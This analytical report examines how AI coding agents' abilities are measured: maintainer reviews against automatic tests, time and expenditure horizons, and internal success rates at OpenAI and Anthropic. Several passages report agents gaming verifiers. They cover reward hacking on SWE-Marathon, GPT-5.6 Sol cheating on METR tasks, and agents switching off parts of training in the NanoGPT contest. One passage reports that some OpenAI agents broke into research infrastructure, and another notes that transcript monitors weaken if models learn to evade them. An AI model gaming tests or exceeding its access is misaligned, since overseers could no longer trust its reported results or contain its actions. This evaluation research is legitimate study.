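The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the example model's adjusted score between about 43% and 63%. METR didn't include this uncertainty in its error bars. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the project or the reviewer has higher standards. But the gap was substantial in all three projects, and the main result doesn't depend on the exact adjustment.

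Maintainers rejected patches for three kinds of reason. Some patches didn't properly solve the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. A patch that doesn't solve the problem is useless, whereas a badly written one may still work well for users and mostly burden the next engineer who has to change it.

Newer models' mistakes were less serious. Reviewers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were now due to poor code quality alone rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. An agent can evidently improve without getting many more patches accepted, because reviewers reject patches that still have faults.

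METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to one they would merge, to check whether they were rejecting patches over minor problems. Human patches averaged about 90%, and 85% of them reached at least 80%. When METR counted every patch that reached 80% as a success, the agents' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so minor problems don't fully explain the gap.

How success is judged also changes the time horizon. On these issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by automatic tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. For GPT-5, the figures were 39 minutes and 2 minutes. METR had to extrapolate to get these horizons because most of the issues are short and similar in length, so the exact minutes mean little, but the large gap between the two methods is reliable.

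It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study supports lowering an estimate of what agents could do in 2025, but it doesn't show that real progress is slower than measured progress.

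The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* gives the main result in its headline, but each patch was submitted only once. Human developers usually get comments and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. METR explicitly doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, and the average human patch changed only about 17 lines, so the gap between passing the test and satisfying a maintainer could be smaller or larger for current models on large projects.

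METR's maintainers found little sign that the tests were too strict. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a failed patch for only one of the issues. This count could miss some overly strict tests, because a maintainer might reject a correct patch for its style. A flawed test also changes a result only when it rejects a correct patch, and the weaker models of 2024 and 2025 often failed because their code was wrong. As models improve, flawed tests will cause a larger share of their remaining failures, which is probably why OpenAI's figure was much higher, at 59.4%, on problems that models still failed.

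### How the result holds up in use

All 47 human patches had already been accepted into widely used software, yet when maintainers of the same projects reviewed them, they rejected about a third. Some of these rejections may reflect standards that have risen since, and others are presumably a matter of taste.

Code can also pass the tests and satisfy the reviewer but still fail later, as the 19 faults that got through in the Bun port show. TechRadar reports that OpenAI researchers have to watch agents closely because assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix. A program that recorded only whether the agent had finished would count those assignments as successes.

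Time spent on such corrections can cancel the benefit of using an agent. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI. The slowdown surprised METR and other experts, because the best models of the time could already resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR now thinks the maintainers' verdicts make the slowdown slightly less surprising. The verdicts are only weak evidence about it, because the developers were using AI as an assistant rather than handing it whole tasks, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

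### Passing the test without doing the work

Desai and colleagues found attempts at reward hacking in 13.8% of the 1,300 runs on SWE-Marathon, or about 180 runs. Before accepting a task, they had used an adversarial agent to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and had closed the loopholes it found.

A language model read the record of each run and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest engineering scored about 0. A score of 0.3 marked the first action that looked like an exploit, such as opening a file that contained the solution. A score of 0.85 or higher meant that the finished work itself contained a deliberate way around the verifier. Desai and colleagues counted a hack as successful only if the work also passed.

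The 13.8% therefore measures how often agents tried something improper, and is only weak evidence of how many scores are false. It also depends on what the language model counted as cheating rather than curiosity. Other suites have similar problems. Desai and colleagues cite a study of five major benchmarks for agents that work through a text terminal, in which over 15% of the tasks had verifiers that an agent could exploit. Long projects make this worse because they give an agent hours to examine the scoring.

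Reading the record of a run catches cheating that a check of the final result misses. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases of cheating. Desai and colleagues point out that such a review works less well if a company trains its models to avoid being caught by it.

Once evaluators have found the cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that its time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated those runs. METR published three figures for the time horizon, each using a different scoring rule. The middle column below shows how each rule scores an invented task with six runs, of which two succeed honestly, two fail honestly and two pass by cheating.

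| Treatment of runs with cheating | Success rate on the invented task | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 2 of 6, or 33% | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 2 of 4, or 50% | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | 4 of 6, or 67% | Over 270 hours |

Counting the runs where the model cheated as failures makes sense for an employer, who doesn't get the work either way. Using that rule to measure ability assumes that a model that cheated couldn't have done the task honestly. That will sometimes be wrong, since a model may cheat only because cheating is quicker, and then 11.3 hours is too low an estimate of its ability.

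Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated assumes that they would otherwise have gone about as well as the other runs. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, most of the discarded runs would have failed without the cheating, and the estimate of 71 hours would be too high.

Counting the runs as successes assumes either that the model could have done all those tasks honestly or that only a passing score matters. Few people would defend either assumption, but an evaluator who trusted the verifier without checking what the model did would count them this way.

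The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than 16 months of progress at METR's latest growth rate. The figures of 71 and 270 hours depend on extending a fitted curve far beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes a person about 30 hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve were as steep as Claude Opus 4.5's, the three horizons would correspond to success rates of about 36%, 62% and 78% on 30-hour tasks. With so few long tasks, a handful of disputed ones can make that much difference. METR didn't regard the figures as robust. The lowest is still of practical use as an estimate of how long a task can be before the model delivers honest work less than half the time.

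### Work that has no automatic test

Nobody can write a test for some kinds of work. An engineer may have to judge which of two designs will be easier to extend, or decide that a feature isn't worth building. METR's original suite includes few such decisions. Witkin quotes the original paper's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments". Naam calls this a selection bias, because evaluators who need to score tasks automatically will choose clear-cut ones.

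Training, like testing, favours tasks whose success is easy to check. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. This is good reason to expect models to be worse at such work, and to expect test scores to hide the weakness.

Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure some of it directly by having models design new evaluations of AI systems and score philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research, because that research requires judging ideas as well as carrying them out.

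Models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Press accounts differ on how far the models fell short. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that "no model cleared the bar" on work requiring judgement. But Newsroom America quotes METR as saying that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

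METR's wording may be consistent with the finding that no design was useful, because a design could be sound enough to discuss and still not be worth building. A forecaster might conclude from Faisal's summary that models are simply failing, but from METR's that they went from clearly inadequate to marginal in a year. METR's version is the better guide, though "borderline" is a judgement by a few people at one organisation. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

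Philosophical arguments are especially hard to score because they have no answer key. People have to set the standard, so a model with good but unusual judgement could lose marks for disagreeing with them. The evaluation-design task avoids some of this difficulty because METR's researchers build evaluations for a living and were judging whether they could use the result themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues used similarly well-placed judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly, so the failure wasn't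 limited to one company's model.

Two cases are very few, and the authors may have favoured their own approach. NeurIPS also rejects most submissions, so rejection alone doesn't put an agent below the average researcher. But the study separates two abilities that are easy to confuse, because the agents could write and run the code for a research project without help but did not produce research that the people who knew the question best would accept.

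### Which judges should an engineering AI satisfy?

Kirgis and colleagues' agents did what an engineering AI is supposed to do, if we define that job narrowly and let someone else supply the questions and judge the answers. The objection to this definition is that engineers make many such judgements themselves, and an agent that can't make them needs a person nearby.

Automatic tests alone are a reasonable standard when a complete and independent set of them already exists. Someone moving a program to another language mostly wants it to behave as before, and tests can check that thoroughly. Two people who disagree about AI will also get the same result from them, provided someone checks for cheating. Tests alone aren't enough for an ordinary project, though, because an engineering AI has to deliver a finished result, and a maintainer may still have to rewrite a patch that passes the tests.

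An engineering AI should therefore also have to satisfy expert reviewers, with as many rounds of comments as a human contributor would get. Reviewers should see its work mixed with human work, without knowing which is which, and the standard should be the human acceptance rate rather than 100%. This means that "without human help" has to allow for ordinary review, as it does for people.

If maintainers accept 68% of human patches and 50% of an agent's, an evaluator would need about 110 patches from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is manageable for patches of 17 lines. But if each project takes a person a month, the 110 human projects alone would take more than nine years of labour, so evaluators will probably have to judge agents' work on long projects from a few cases.

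How well the work holds up in later use is a poor requirement for calling something an engineering AI, because the results come too late and depend partly on the people who maintain the code. It is still the best check on the other two standards. An evaluator could count the faults that users find in accepted work over its first three months and compare them with the faults in similar work by people. The Bun port does fairly well by all three standards, and it would count as the work of an engineering AI if Sumner had not supervised it.

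## Success rates on real work inside AI companies

AI companies also have records of the work their own staff give to agents every day. These are real tasks, so they come with the vague instructions and half-documented code that benchmarks mostly leave out. The person who asked for the work wants to use it, so they will often notice if it's wrong.

To calculate a success rate from its records, a company has to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, decide whether the agent succeeded, and check whether anyone intervened. These judgments are less certain than they are in a benchmark. A benchmark also gives every model the same tasks, while a company sees only the tasks its staff chose to delegate, and those choices shift as the models change.

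The choice of which tasks to give an agent can hide progress. Suppose researchers give an agent 80 routine repairs and 20 difficult ones. It completes 60% of the routine ones and 10% of the difficult ones, or 50% overall. The next model completes 70% of the routine repairs and 20% of the difficult ones. Because it is better, the researchers give it 50 of each, and its overall rate falls to 45%. The success rate can also rise without a better model if staff learn which jobs an agent botches and stop handing them over. Sorting tasks by length solves only part of the problem, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

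### OpenAI's two studies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, gave monthly success rates from January to July. An AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimates of how long they would have taken a person, but did not time people doing them. Success rates generally rose in several of the length groups. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

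OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This skews the success rate if the unclear cases succeeded more or less often than the rest. For example, with 40 successes, 40 failures and 20 unclear cases, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI didn't report how many cases it left out in September, or how often people agreed with the classifier.

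The study counts everyone in OpenAI's research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Much of the work is therefore ordinary software engineering, so the results are more relevant to a coding AI than the word "research" suggests.

On 18 November OpenAI published an update under the same main title, and its figures are stricter because they count only tasks that agents completed without intervention. These are the rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update:

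| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. METR's formula can convert these success rates into a rough time horizon. If the typical task in each group takes the geometric mean of its range (2.8 or 5.7 hours), the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest update. Two data points per month are too few to fit a curve reliably, but they suggest that agents improved quickly on real work too.

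However, OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in delegation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also notes that OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison. Combining the September and November figures into one series could therefore make a change of method look like a change in the agents.

### Watching a run and writing the code

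Success rates vary widely by type of work, which the average does not show. OpenAI's summary gives the rates for monitoring and launching training runs and for inference code. TechRadar and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reported other rates from the same study. The estimates cover roughly August to mid-October.

| Type of work | Success without intervention |
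|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

A training run can last for days, and monitoring it mostly means watching for faults. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, so it has to be fast and work with a lot of other software. Writing that code is much closer than monitoring to what an engineering AI is supposed to do, and agents completed only a quarter of those tasks alone. The lower rows are therefore better evidence than the 46% average of whether agents can replace software engineers.

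These differences also help test how much of the rise since March could have come from changes in what staff delegate. In September, OpenAI found that staff were using agents noticeably more for technical help and monitoring than in January, and agents are best at these kinds of work. Moving 10% of all assignments from inference code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 5.4 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. About 43% of all assignments would have had to move to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%. A shift that large seems unlikely, so the agents probably did get better. But a smaller shift could explain some of the gain, and staff may also have given agents harder tasks within each type of work, which would hide some of the improvement.

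These success rates cover only work that staff delegated, so they can't show how much of a researcher's whole job an agent could do. For example, OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning accounted for only a tiny share of the text that agents generated.

### Heavy use and high opinions

OpenAI also measures how much its staff use agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, up from $1,500 in September. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000. Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays, which requires running several at once. More than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at their daily peak.

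These figures measure elapsed running time and cost, so they have the same weakness as Anthropic's 30-hour run. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds to both. OpenAI says spending might also rise for other reasons, such as a switch to more expensive models or changes to the scaffold. The figures show that researchers find it worth starting a lot of agents. At their peak, more than a tenth of the researchers had 16 agents running at once, which is too many for anyone to watch closely, so they may have checked the results afterwards instead.

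OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. These choices were hypothetical, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

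The interviews are more informative about what agents leave to people. Researchers credited humans with every main idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Some researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Codex's suggestion was a real contribution, but it was working with a person, so the example shows little about what it could do alone.

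### Naam's 16 minutes and 9 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He puts the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents can do with 80% success, at about 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google estimate uses a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

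Naam estimated 80% benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They are 33 times longer than the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one at Google, which works out to benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. Naam concludes that agents are impressive but far less capable in real use than the benchmarks imply.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-world horizons grew as quickly as benchmark horizons, they would reach today's benchmark level in about a year and a half at METR's latest pace. But Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening.

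The rates in OpenAI's November summary partly support Naam. The same rough calculation that gave a 50% horizon of two and a quarter hours in October gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to his figure. The 80% horizon in March was about 13 minutes, so it grew by only about a quarter in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Both growth figures come from the same four percentages, which can therefore be used to argue that progress on real work is either fast or slow.

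The 80% figure is much less certain than the other, because it depends on extending the curve down to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If the October rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks were 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes. At 36%, it would be 13 minutes, and there would have been no growth. Naam also had OpenAI's data for shorter tasks, so his estimate should be better than this one. Still, five months of data are a weak basis for estimating how fast the horizon is growing.

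The period he chose was also unusual. In July, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research environments after discovering that some of its agents had broken into its research infrastructure. In August, it added restrictions on its most capable model. These measures may have made some tasks harder for agents or pushed staff towards weaker models, but OpenAI hasn't estimated their effect on success rates.

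### How much of the gap is real

Some assignments fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent. A researcher may ask for something impossible, forget to mention an important file or change their mind. If 10% of all tasks were hopeless for such reasons, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a success curve as flat as the one that fits OpenAI's October rates, the measured 80% horizon would be only slightly more than a third of what it would be without the hopeless tasks.

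Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, and he reports that his overall conclusions hold under other assumptions about the size of the correction. The correction seems to apply only to OpenAI, so the figures of 16 and nine minutes are a poor basis for comparing the two companies' agents.

It would help to know how often people succeed at the same assignments. In METR's review study, maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches. If OpenAI's engineers satisfied their colleagues 80% of the time only on quite short jobs, a 16-minute horizon would be weaker evidence about the limits of agents. OpenAI's summary includes no such comparison, and making one would be expensive because people would have to repeat work that agents had already attempted.

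Errors in the estimated human times also shorten the 80% horizon. Some tasks estimated at ten minutes will really take two hours, and when an agent fails at them, its measured success rate on short tasks falls. Such errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length, so it falls to 80% at a shorter length.

The most important correction is for how fast the people being timed work. If OpenAI's human times reflect insiders who work ten times faster than METR's baseliners, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a baseliner 160, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about three. Naam is right that even this wouldn't close the gap, but the remaining factor of three is close to what Greenblatt already expected when he guessed that models can handle tasks only half or a third as long inside AI companies as in METR's suite.

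Ten is the upper end of the range, though, and nobody has measured the ratio at OpenAI. If insiders are only three times faster, the gap is still 11-fold.

The benchmark side is also uncertain. METR never measured 80% horizons of six to nine hours, so Naam's estimates rely on the index. METR's chart gives roughly four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that figure would reduce the OpenAI gap from 33 times to 15, before any correction for insiders, but the result would be no more exact because it compares models from different companies and months.

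Naam acknowledges that both METR and the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts he criticises, expected some gap. His claim that real-world capabilities are growing much more slowly is more important but less well supported. It would become convincing if OpenAI's 80% horizon stayed near 16 minutes through 2027 while benchmark scores kept rising, especially if OpenAI also tested each new model on the same set of past assignments, so that changes in what people delegate wouldn't affect the result.

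### What an improvement costs

Duration is an indirect measure of how useful an agent is. METR's expenditure horizon uses money instead. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* explains that METR compares what an agent and a person must each spend to make the same improvement. This spending includes human labour, the agent's running costs and computing power for experiments. Agents tend to be cheaper for small, easy gains, and people tend to be cheaper for larger ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people are equally good value.

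METR estimated how much labour goes into improving results on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of labour for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure is very uncertain, and the contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

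The agents started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

At the human rate, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%. The best agent therefore got most of its 1.5% improvement from the first third of its budget, and the remaining $6,700 added very little. The agent still had time to work, but its further ideas weren't worth the money.

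The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, though many weren't very original. He liked one low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5 but thought most of the rest were changes to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

This experiment tests autonomy more directly than OpenAI's success rates do, because the agents worked alone and their results had a measurable value. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a partly finished job counts as a success. But it covers only one project, which people had already optimised heavily, so easy improvements were scarce. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, so the agents' contribution was tiny by comparison. METR also didn't test models released in the summer of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6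 Sol, and newer agents may do much better.

The expenditure horizon doesn't measure how much agents help people who use them well. A researcher could choose a promising idea and let an agent do the coding, and together they might cost less than either working alone. METR suggests comparing the same researchers with and without AI, but such an experiment is hard to organise.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

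In its investigation of Anthropic, METR tried to measure the combined effect of people and AI on the company's progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

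The estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast comes mainly from AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said this might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

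Naam points out that Anthropic was behind its competitors for part of the earlier period, so catching up could also account for some of the acceleration. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR is confident that the growth of training compute, the computing power used for training, hadn't accelerated, but more staff or more computing power for experiments could still be explanations.

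Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than the index shows. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gathered these figures from informal polls and interviews, and they may be too high. They could also be roughly right for some tasks without making the company 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the work 12-fold and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the work as a whole takes about half as long.

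Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could show others how to go faster.

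His reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important part of the question, how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR itself had considerable doubts. Much of the evidence it saw had more than one plausible interpretation, and its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is a guess.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written before Naam's article, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He also notes that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The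 results for public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace.

Mowshowitz and Naam could both be right about the present. Agents that can reliably do only short jobs on their own can still double a company's pace if skilled people give them many such jobs and fix what goes wrong. METR found that people remained in control at Anthropic and mostly used AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The pace of improvement is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could finish an engineering project without those people.

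KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the improvement is limited to what METR calls "well specified tasks". The growth rate of an index built from benchmarks could double while judgement on messy projects improved much more slowly. Naam found the same gap between benchmarks and work at OpenAI, and METR's figure of 1.9 does not show that it has narrowed.

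### The share of work that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to put it into use. Asking for approval does little to count against Claude's autonomy, because most companies would want a new employee to do the same.

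The index weights tasks by human working time. If a week's work consists of one 30-hour project led by a person and ten one-hour jobs led by Claude, Claude leads 10 of the 11 tasks but only 25% of the work. This weighting prevents many trivial jobs from dominating the result, but an error in the estimated length of a few big projects can change the index a lot.

Anthropic's index includes work that staff don't delegate, which OpenAI's success rate leaves out. An agent could complete 90% of the tasks people give it but lead only 5% of the work, because they give it so little. The index is therefore the better measure of how far automation has spread through a company. OpenAI's success rate is better for judging how likely an agent is to finish its next job alone, since the index can count Claude as leading a task even when a supervisor corrects it several times.

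The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large for small errors to explain, but it may exaggerate how much Claude's abilities improved. Staff who have just learned to trust an agent may hand over a lot of work that the previous model could already have done. Anthropic also uses Claude for some of the ratings, and if newer versions apply a looser standard for what counts as leading a task, the index will rise for that reason alone. Anthropic could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and by having one fixed version of Claude rate the work from both February and August.

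## Milestones that name a stage of automation

Anthropic's index can rise a little every month, so nobody could use it to say when AI took over engineering. Forecasters and AI companies have therefore named milestones, stages of automation that AI could reach on a particular date. Some describe the tasks an AI can do, some whether it could replace a company's staff, and others how much faster research goes.

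Two of the best-known milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined the scenario's "superhuman coder". The group's later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses a weaker milestone, the "automated coder".

| Milestone | What someone would observe | Who would decide | Status in late 2026 |
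|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | | | |
| 8-hour AI (Greenblatt) | Agents complete half of an AI company's self-contained eight-hour engineering tasks | Anyone with the company's records | The evidence conflicts |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Agents do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a person days | OpenAI | OpenAI says it has reached this |
| **Staff** | | | |
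| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Coding goes as fast with AI alone as with people alone | The company, if it made the comparison | Its authors expect it later |
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | 30 agents per engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer | The company | Its authors expect it later |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | AI advances AI research under human supervision | OpenAI | OpenAI's target is March 2028 |
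| **Pace** | | | |
| Two years of progress in one (Anthropic) | AI progress runs at double an earlier pace | Anthropic, or outsiders with access to its data | METR's estimate is close |

### Tasks an AI can do

Greenblatt's 8-hour AI completes about half of the reasonably self-contained engineering tasks at an AI company that take a person eight hours. A task counts as shorter than eight hours if a fifth of randomly chosen research engineers at the company would complete it in that time with no special preparation. The other engineers may take longer or fail, so these tasks can be harder than ones a typical engineer finishes in that time.

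In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt guesses an AI's horizon on such internal tasks by halving its METR horizon. That conversion would have made Claude Mythos Preview, with its 16-hour METR horizon, an 8-hour AI in spring 2026. But in October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's tasks aren't all self-contained. Still, records of real work are better evidence than a halved benchmark score, and they suggest that OpenAI's agents hadn't reached this milestone.

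OpenAI's research intern is the only milestone in the table whose author claims to have reached it. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in October 2025 "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the same goal as AI research "on the level of a research intern".

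When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the goal, it defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is easier to satisfy than a comparison with a human intern, who also learns the project over a summer and needs less direction by the end. The definition doesn't set a success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in ten could qualify.

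OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement carried the company's name rather than an author's. What agents did in the Bun port and in Greenblatt's experiments makes the claim easy to believe, but it also means the claim adds little to what was already known.

### Replacing the staff

Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder as an AI system whose agents each do the coding tasks of AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments, but not coming up with them or deciding which matter most. The agents must be able to work in any researcher's area of expertise, and the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers.

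For a company with 1,000 research engineers, that means 30,000 agents with the output of 900,000 copies of its best engineer. An automated coder only has to match the 1,000 engineers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* considers this milestone reached if an AI company could remove all its human coders and still work as fast as it would with them and no AI. The automated coder, too, may use only 5% of the company's computing power.

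The definitions are easy to misread. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about risks from AI, the interviewer Daniel Filan at first thought the superhuman coder was the weaker milestone. He took the definition to mean that 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, would together match the existing staff. Lifland explained that the comparison is with a human workforce 30 times larger and faster.

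In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restated the automated coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company can reach this point without laying anyone off, so someone watching for layoffs could miss it. Suppose a company's engineers could build 100 features a year without AI, its agents could build 100 without engineers, and together they could build 250. The company has reached the milestone, but it has good reason to keep its engineers because it would lose 150 features a year without them.

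OpenAI's milestone of an automated AI researcher is much vaguer. The company describes a system that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. It doesn't specify how much of the research the system must do or how closely people may supervise it. Codex already met a loose reading of the milestone when it suggested the change that made a researcher's idea work, but a strict reading would require the system to replace researchers.

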